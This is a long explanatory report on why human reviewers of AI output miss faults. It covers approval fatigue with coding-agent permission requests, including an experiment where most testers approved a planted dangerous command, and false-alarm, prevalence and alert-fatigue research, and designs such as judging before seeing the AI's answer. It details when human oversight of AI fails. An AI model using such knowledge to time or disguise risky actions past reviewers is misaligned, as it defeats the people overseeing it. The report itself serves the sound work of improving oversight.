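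Learning can also produce a decline that looks like fatigue, because people who discover that faults are rare expect fewer and object less often. Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks* that people detected fewer targets over time but were more often right when there was no target. They also responded faster, whereas tired people would normally slow down. Carson and colleagues think that participants increasingly answered "no signal" through a mixture of fatigue, learned strategy and fading memory.

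Lupiáñez and colleagues doubt that any one theory will explain the whole decline in detection, and the evidence supports them. A reviewer may object less often because faults have been rare, miss some faults because their mind has wandered, and try less hard because other work seems more valuable.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Mackworth's participants responded only when they saw a skip, but a person who supervises an AI agent often has to click to approve every harmless request. In a similar laboratory test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people see digits one after another and press a key for each one except, for example, 3. Klein and Feltmate report that people who wrongly press the key more often also report more lapses in daily life. The digits are easy to tell apart, and a recent study they cite links the errors to a readiness to press the key. A habit of approving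 could likewise lead a reviewer to accept a command they would have recognised as dangerous if they had stopped to read it.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes the rate to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Neither post explains how the company calculated its figure, so the difference may not reflect a change in users' behavior.

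A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 200 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they do still object to some requests in the same product. But a plan sets the direction of the work, and a user can reject it simply because they would prefer another approach. A request to run one command raises a narrower issue and interrupts work already under way. The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands therefore reflects both how much attention users paid and how often there was something to reject.

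By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules in practice allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off entirely. These users had decided that the requests weren't worth the interruption, a more deliberate response than clicking without reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could also reinforce itself, because developers use human feedback to train models.

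### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch a dangerous request, but presented the work as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command never ran anything harmful.

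Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, which now replaces most of these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length. Only six testers blocked a command that the check allowed.

The overall figure was 13.6%, and with so many testers, the true rate for similar people in the same conditions is probably between 12% and 16%. The rate for developers at work is much less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may not have known what was normal in that environment. Some may have read the command and reasoned that it could do no real damage in a test. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

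Approval fatigue could explain the fall in detection from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may include more people who approved everything immediately, because they get through more requests than people who read each one.

Suppose half of the testers were careful and blocked 30% of dangerous commands, the other half were hasty and blocked 5%, and neither group changed during the session. If both groups saw the dangerous command early, they would block 17.5% overall. If only hasty testers reached 50 requests, the late block rate would be 5%. This invented example is extreme, but it reproduces almost the whole fall without any fatigue. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would need to have every tester complete the same number of requests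 and randomize when the dangerous one appeared. Anthropic doesn't report doing so, or how many testers were in the early and late groups.

About 83% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session approved it, so most of the failure was not due to fatigue, even if fatigue caused the whole fall in detection later on. Testers may have approved the command out of habit from earlier work with similar tools, because the stakes were low, or because they trusted the agent. Shorter sessions would not remove any of these causes.

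The results also omit how many safe commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. Still, Anthropic describes the command as clearly dangerous, and people who miss obvious faults usually haven't read them. Habit or lapses in attention therefore seem more likely than a failure to recognise danger, at least among testers who understood shell commands.

Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to make the automated check the default in a product it sells. It therefore had an interest in human reviewers doing poorly, although an outside vendor recorded the responses. The experiment is good evidence that people in this kind of setting approve most dangerous requests, but weaker evidence of how much worse they become as a session goes on.

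### The "brain fry" survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (March 2026). Among those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity".

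Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the workers most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents. Bedard and colleagues link intensive oversight in particular to mental strain, and that strain to more errors, decision fatigue and a wish to quit.

The survey also suggests that burnout and the strain of oversight are different. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* reports that people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores, but not less mental fatigue. This may be because AI removes tedious work but adds the more demanding job of checking. The lower burnout could also be because people who can hand over their routine tasks have better jobs in other ways.

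The 14% includes everyone who said they had ever felt this way, whether for one afternoon or every day. The question also named AI as the cause, so a respondent with a heavy workload, poor sleep and three AI agents to supervise had to decide which was to blame, and people are often poor judges of that.

Because the survey questioned people only once, it can't establish whether overseeing agents exhausts people or exhausted people hand more work to agents. A demanding job could also cause both, and Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Axios that the problem affected people whom others saw as very high performers. Bedard and colleagues nevertheless claim that brain fry can increase employee errors, though the survey didn't measure what share of errors anyone caught. Testing that claim would require following the same people over time, or changing how much oversight they do, and counting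 the errors they miss.

### How fatigue adds to confusion and deference

A finance director in the survey described fatigue turning into confusion after a long exchange with an AI about a piece of work. The director reported, "I couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense", and had to come back to it the next day. One recollection can't show how common this is, but it matches what the theories of lapses would predict for anyone who has to follow a long piece of work.

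Even a small lapse rate matters when understanding depends on several earlier steps. Suppose a reviewer can judge an agent's request only if they took in five earlier messages, and that they lapse on each one independently and never go back. At the 5% lapse rate that Gyles and colleagues estimated early in their task, the reviewer would take in all five messages 77% of the time. At the later rate of 7%, this falls to 70%. A reviewer whose mind wandered may not realise that they missed anything.

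Overload, like tiredness, can make people miss errors, even when they are fully awake. This may have happened when a model's formula distracted people from the odd apartment, though that experiment didn't test whether people got worse as they tired.

Tiredness may also make reviewers defer more to the AI by making each check feel harder. People in the maze experiments accepted more wrong answers when checking was hard work. Drawing on psychology, Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic judgement, and that people find it hard to switch to slow, deliberate analysis in the middle of a task, especially when mentally overloaded. A reviewer who has approved 40 harmless requests may therefore have trouble giving the forty-first the attention it needs.

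There is little direct evidence for these arguments. The closest finding is that pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight under a countdown, but a countdown tests the effect of time pressure rather than fatigue.

Fatigue can also look like deference. Participants in the clock test who stopped paying attention gave no response, but a reviewer who stops paying attention may keep clicking "approve", which counts as agreeing with the AI. In the log, this approval looks the same as one from a reviewer who read the request and trusted the agent too much. Being less trusting would help only the reviewer who read the request.

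People don't always perform worse as a session goes on. The participants in the cybersecurity task got better at judging the readings, even as their attention lapsed more often. The programmers who checked a coding agent's work also did better after they got feedback. Practice and feedback can offset some of the effects of time, at least over sessions as short as these.

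## How false alarms and rare faults change the reviewer's response

Even a rested reviewer at the start of a shift will miss faults if most alerts are false or faults are rare. People learn from experience how reliable the alerts are and how often faults occur, and they adjust their effort accordingly.

### Why most alerts are false

When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alerts, because a small error rate across a huge number of sound items produces more alerts than the few real faults do. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 17,441 hospital stays, of which 557 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 388 of those 557 stays (70%) and in 3,144 of the other 16,884 (19%), so only 11% of its 3,532 alerts were true.

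Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, matters more to staff than the detection rate because it describes what they find when they respond. It depends heavily on the base rate. If half the stays had involved sepsis, the same model's alerts would have been right 79% of the time.

Detectors that monitor computer networks for intruders often have a higher share of false alerts than the sepsis model. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), more than 90% of their alerts are typically false, and for many systems the figure is as high as 99%.

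### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, people who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, or not at all. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

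Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 30% of them, they make the right choice 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). They would be right 70% of the time if they ignored every alarm.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers in a simulated chemical plant. In every group, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants knew the percentage of true alarms for their group but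 could not check individual alarms.

In the second half of the experiment, participants answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Among the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all of them.

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check an alarm by opening an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. When 90% of alarms were true, participants made the right decision on 87%, because they often accepted alarms without checking. Checking left less time for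 arithmetic, so participants with unreliable alarms completed about 61 tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of alarms, even though a check took about 14 seconds. In a fourth experiment, Manzey and colleagues added another task, and the extra workload did affect the result. A reviewer of AI output also rarely has a check as decisive as that image.

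### A test with security alerts

Security analysts usually have some evidence to weigh, though it may be inconclusive. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, 52 volunteers at a university judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. They had a guide with typical travel times and other clues, but nobody told them how reliable the alerts were. One participant was excluded for failing an attention check, which left 51.

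| Median result | 25 of 50 alerts true | 7 of 50 alerts true |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were true | 80% | 33% |
| All verdicts correct | 74% | 76% |
| Total time | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop from 80% to 33% is almost entirely due to the smaller proportion of true alerts, not worse judgement. On average, the group with 25 true alerts escalated 78% of them and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 28% of the false ones. At those rates, only 31% of escalations would have been true if there had been seven true alerts and 43 false ones. The group that actually had this mix escalated about 23% of its false alerts, slightly less than the first group.

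The time people spent on each alert rose from 15.6 to 21.4 seconds. This resembles Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, where people checked, more than their first, where people ignored. Average detection fell from 78% to 69%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven true alerts per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The researchers also cite work by Sawyer and Hancock on phishing emails, in which detection fell as malicious messages became rarer, and suggest that detection may suffer only when true alerts are very scarce.

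### The prevalence effect

Reviewers who have no detector to direct them must check everything for faults. They tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Misses rose from 7% to 30% of targets when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

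This is awkward for AI review, because a more accurate AI leaves the reviewer fewer faults to find. The reviewer still misses fewer faults in total, but each one that occurs is more likely to be missed. At Wolfe's rates, people doing 1,000 searches would miss 35 targets if 500 were present and three if only 10 were present, which makes each rare target about four times as likely to be missed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's criterion for reporting a target became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The direction of the criterion shift is much more certain than its size.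 The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The researchers could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Feedback made the shift larger. People who were told after every item whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a fault than people who were not, presumably because they were nearly always told that there had been nothing to find. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did better after feedback, but four of their six tasks contained defects, so feedback would not have taught them that faults were rare. Reviewers of AI output seldom find out so quickly whether they were right, so laboratory studies that give feedback after every item may overstate the effect for them.

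Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people who searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. The two explanations are hard to separate because lapses of attention also make the measured criterion stricter. But lapses should lower measured sensitivity too, and Caruso and colleagues' results allow for only a small drop.

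### Alarms and warnings in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best measurements of how people respond to unreliable alerts at work. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. In intensive care, 76% of these alarms correctly reported the patient's state, but most of those still required no action.

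The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. The table gives the averages from their statistical model.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

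Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would a busy shift, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or the severity of a patient's illness. The raw ward figures also fit the model imperfectly. The median response was fastest, at 8.3 minutes, after 80 or more such alarms, but the average rose because a quarter of responses in that group took almost an hour or longer.

Nurses respond faster to some alarms than to others. In a later study led by Bonafide, only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Nurses still responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*.

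In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and milder ones in 132. The median rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for severe alarms, but for about every five for milder ones. Some staff may have confirmed alarms just to stop the noise, so these times don't necessarily show how quickly they helped patients.

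Doctors accept few of the alerts that appear on their screens. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

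Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that the number of alerts and their lack of new information are more likely reasons clinicians did not accept them than tiredness or familiarity alone. But the study couldn't rule out that patients who trigger many reminders also need more care than fits into one visit.

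More specific warnings can have a much higher acceptance rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%). They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because the earlier use gave them some evidence that the patient could tolerate it.

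These acceptance rates don't measure how often reviewers caught errors, because the records don't show which warnings were justified. Figures about security teams have the same problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, said they could not act on 67% of them, and considered 83% false. These figures describe a heavy workload but don't measure how often analysts dismissed real attacks.

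### A worked example: where to set the threshold

A detector that catches fewer faults may help an organisation catch more overall if it also raises fewer false alerts, because long queues of false alerts can make reviewers less effective. The figures in this example, including the reviewers' performance, are assumed.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones (0.02 × 9,990). At three minutes each, reviewing all 209 takes over ten hours. A stricter setting catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 0.3% of the sound ones, which gives 7 true alerts and about 30 false ones.

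| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 7 |
| All alerts | 209 | 37 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 4% | 19% |
| Review time | 10.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| True alerts that reviewers confirm (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
| Faults caught in the end | 5.4 of 10 (54%) | 6.3 of 10 (63%) |

Both settings have a d' of about 3.3, so they distinguish faults from non-faults about equally well. The strict setting only requires more evidence before raising an alert. It gives better results here because reviewers confirm many more of the true alerts in its shorter queue.

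The result depends on that assumption. If reviewers confirmed 90% of true alerts in both queues, they would catch 81% of faults at the lenient setting and 63% at the strict one. If they confirmed 90% in the short queue, the lenient setting would catch more faults as long as they confirmed more than 70% in the long one. In the experiment with login alerts, average detection was 78% in one group and 69% in the other, a much smaller gap than this example assumes. An organisation would have to measure its own reviewers' confirmation rates at both settings before choosing between them.

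The lenient setting adds 172 alerts, which take 8.6 hours to review and contain two more true faults. Even perfect reviewers would therefore spend about 4.3 hours for each extra fault they find. That may be worthwhile for a leaked password but not for a spelling mistake.

### A bias or a sensible adaptation?

Whether ignoring unreliable alerts is a mistake depends on how serious a missed fault would be and whether the reviewer can check. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants gained two points for a right decision, lost two for a wrong one, and could not investigate, so those who ignored alarms that were usually false were maximising their score. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described a similar choice: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

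The stricter criterion in the prevalence effect can be just as reasonable. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors:

c = ln(ratio of sound to faulty outputs × cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Take the reviewer from the earlier examples, with a d' of 2.12, and suppose that both errors cost the same. The reviewer who makes the fewest errors would then catch these shares of the faults:

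| Share of outputs that are faulty | Best criterion | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% |
| 10% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1% | 2.17 | 13% |

A reviewer who lets 87% of rare faults through may therefore be maximizing overall accuracy. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best criterion at a base rate of 1% returns to 0. The reviewer should then catch 86% of faults, while wrongly rejecting about 143 sound outputs in every 1,000.

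Reviewers see false alerts every day but almost never experience the consequences of a miss. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose cybersecurity display mixes signs of an intrusion with notices about printer software, some of which the crew can never clear. They argue that the technician is rational to regard the display as noise, but that the consequences are catastrophic when a real attack appears. Their paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, but the same problem arises in the long queue in the worked example, where a reviewer who dismisses all 209 alerts is right 96% of the time but misses every real fault.

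People still seem to care about missed faults, however. When Manzey and colleagues' participants could check alarms, they checked most alarms that were 90% likely to be false, but often accepted alarms without checking when they were 90% likely to be true. The uncertainty and the penalty for an error were the same in both cases, yet participants took much more trouble to avoid a miss. This suggests that much of the cry-wolf effect comes from the lack of a practical way to check, and that attaching the evidence reviewers need to test each alert would help more than urging them to take alerts more seriously.

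An organisation can also remove alerts that call for no action or repeat what the reviewer has already seen. Permission requests from coding agents are candidates for this, because an agent that asks before every command is like a detector that flags everything. Dangerous requests should look different from routine ones, just as the alarm for a lethal heart rhythm differs from other alarms, but only if the system can recognise them reliably.

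Rare faults are harder to design around, because making the AI err more often is not an acceptable fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

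## Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One safeguard is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the AI's answer, because a reviewer can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. A radiologist checking a head scan this way would take four steps.

| Step | What the radiologist does | What the step is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the scan with the AI's highlights and probability hidden | Anchoring on the AI's answer, and neglect of areas it did not mark |
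| 2 | Records a verdict and a level of confidence | Forgetting, or quietly revising, what they thought on their own |
| 3 | Sees the AI's answer and explanation | Missing a bleed that the AI caught |
| 4 | Keeps or changes the verdict, with a reason for any change | Switching to the AI's answer out of automation bias |

No step guards against confirmation bias in favour of the radiologist's own verdict, and the second step may strengthen it.

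The procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an answer. Medicine has older forms, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis becomes final.

### Fingerprints and sequential unmasking

The idea comes from blind review, in which a judge is not told facts that might sway them, such as who wrote a paper. Forensic scientists adapted blind review after experiments showed how easily such facts sway experts.

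After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent man, and other examiners confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each expert received a pair of prints that they had themselves declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague told them it was the mistaken Madrid pair, but asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at some point, but did not know this was the test.

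Only one expert called the prints a match again. Three now called them a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the story, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. The experiment was tiny and its story unusually strong. Nobody re-examined their old prints without the story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency, though three complete reversals out of five would be a lot for experts with such long experience.

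*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes two further experiments. In one, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The other, which is closer to AI review, involved police software that compares an unknown print with a database and returns a ranked list of similar ones. When researchers shuffled the list, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and called it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

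Sequential unmasking began as a remedy for this problem in DNA analysis, in a 2008 letter that appears on Forensic Bioinformatics' *Sequential Unmasking* page. A crime-scene sample often mixes DNA from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may interpret the mixture to fit it. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls this backward reasoning, because the analyst works from the suspect to the evidence. For the same reason, he argues, jurors should hear a recording before reading its transcript.

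A later version, linear sequential unmasking, adds rules for changing the first analysis after the reveal. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners describe the crime scene evidence before they see the suspect's, and then document any change to that first analysis. The method also limits which changes they may make. An expanded version covers other kinds of expert judgement. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

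Stewart and Kukucka similarly recommend that face recognition software, which gives each suggested match a confidence score, hide the scores until the user has recorded a decision. They asked 149 people to compare a photo of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and assigned the scores at random. People rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber (4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the lowest), but the scores made no difference to whom they finally identified. Stewart and Kukucka concede that hiding scores may not prevent bias, but they say it would make the influence of bias visible.

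The analogy with AI review is limited because a fingerprint examiner never needs to know about a confession to compare two prints. Most reviewers should eventually see the AI's answer, since it addresses the question they have to settle and is often right.

### The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test with AI, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

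The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs. They answered first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
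| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions, but it did not raise accuracy overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can infer from the figures that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so people also followed less of its good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that recording an answer first works better than a short wait.

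Buçinca and colleagues found only small average differences in how people rated the designs, although their study is often cited for the finding that people dislike the designs that help them most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted a design less did tend to do better when the AI was wrong.

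The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance.

### Later tests, and some failures

Newer experiments give cognitive forcing mixed support. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested it on the plans that AI writing tools produce before a draft. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another to say how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

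People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if questions, though participants considered the what-if questions more helpful. Neither group's acceptance rate differed significantly from that of people who faced no questions, so the result doesn't show that forcing helped. The raw figures also conflict with the adjusted analysis, in which Ghosh and colleagues accounted for participants' traits and report lower odds of accurate feedback with the assumption questions than with none.

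Controlling the order in which people see information has failed more clearly in forensic psychology. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most of them with no experience of such work, to use a standard scale to assess how likely a fictional rapist was to reoffend. The scale, based on his age and criminal record, put his risk below average. Some participants also read details that the scale does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

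| When participants read the irrelevant details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Reading the details later made almost no difference, and nearly all the departures were towards higher risk. In a second experiment, *Blind to the Truth*, 467 participants assessed a victim's statement. Background information did not affect how they scored the statement on four set criteria, but it strongly biased their final judgement of its credibility. Again, the order did not prevent the bias.

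Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that sequential unmasking would exclude irrelevant details altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists have little guidance on which case information to consider, so they probably often use irrelevant details anyway. Oberlader and Verschuere also acknowledge that they tested only the order of information and not other parts of the method, such as documenting each change. Their participants never recorded an overall judgement before the details arrived.

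Hiding information most likely protects a reviewer's first judgement but not the final one. The eardrum study also suggests this. Its participants had already diagnosed each photograph alone, yet they abandoned more than half of their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

Never showing people the AI's answer avoids this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions about which a model was unsure. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, showed no such imbalance. The paper interprets the imbalance as over-reliance, but this is debatable, because seeing the two answers did not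 make people less accurate even when the model was wrong.

### What a before-and-after record reveals

Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's answer lets an organisation see what the AI changed, even if it doesn't prevent bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) kept such a record for ten radiology residents in Romania. Each resident first assessed images of 223 breasts without the AI, giving a BI-RADS category and a confidence rating for each. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, with the AI's output and their own first ratings. They could change either rating but had to choose a reason from a short list.

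After seeing the AI's answer, residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings, moving closer to two expert radiologists in 131 and further away in 80. These changes barely affected how often residents gave the same category as the experts, which was 46.6% of readings before and 47.6% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Residents also recognised more of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious (category 4 or 5), 82.3% compared with 72.0% before, without raising more false alarms.

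Confidence changed twice as often as the category, and it usually rose. In 325 readings only confidence changed, and the residents' reasons for those changes were quite different.

| Reason given | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 37% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI over the first judgement | 32% | 83% |
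| Other or unclear | 31% | 11% |

A resident who changes a category because of an overlooked finding can check the image for it, but one who changes it out of trust in the AI has nothing to check. A hospital might therefore want to review the 70 readings in which a resident changed the category out of trust. The 83% is harder to interpret, because the list had no option for "the AI agreed with me", and residents who felt reassured may have chosen trust as the nearest answer.

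Measures of reliance leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. For these cases, confidence ratings taken before and after the person sees the AI's answer can at least show whether the agreement reassured them. If confidence rises as much on wrong answers as on right ones, the AI is making reviewers surer without helping them tell the two apart.

The residents' study can't establish how much the AI contributed to the changes. Nobody reread the images without the AI, so a second look or four more weeks of training could explain some of them. The experts' opinion also doesn't prove that a patient had cancer. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

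### During the first reading or after it

Software can mark an image while the radiologist first searches it, or only after they have finished. The case for waiting is strongest where the AI misses something. In the British eye-tracking study, readers who had the AI's prompts on the screen found far fewer of the cancers it had not flagged. If readers search the whole image and write down their findings before seeing the prompts, they can lose a finding only by deliberately withdrawing it.

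Delaying the AI's suggestion should help less when the suggestion is wrong, because the reviewer still sees it before the final verdict. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions after first answering without help. Comparing the medical studies can't show how large the difference is. The mammography experiment showed the AI's category during the reading and the eardrum study showed its probabilities afterwards, but the images, the readers and the share of wrong advice also differed. The residents saw the AI's output only after their first reading, so their results don't show how seeing it earlier would have affected them.

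In a third arrangement, the reviewer never sees the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In a comparison with more than 50,000 choices people made with explainable AI advice, this method was more accurate, except where people did no better than a coin flip. It suits questions with a fixed set of answers, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the person and the AI both make.

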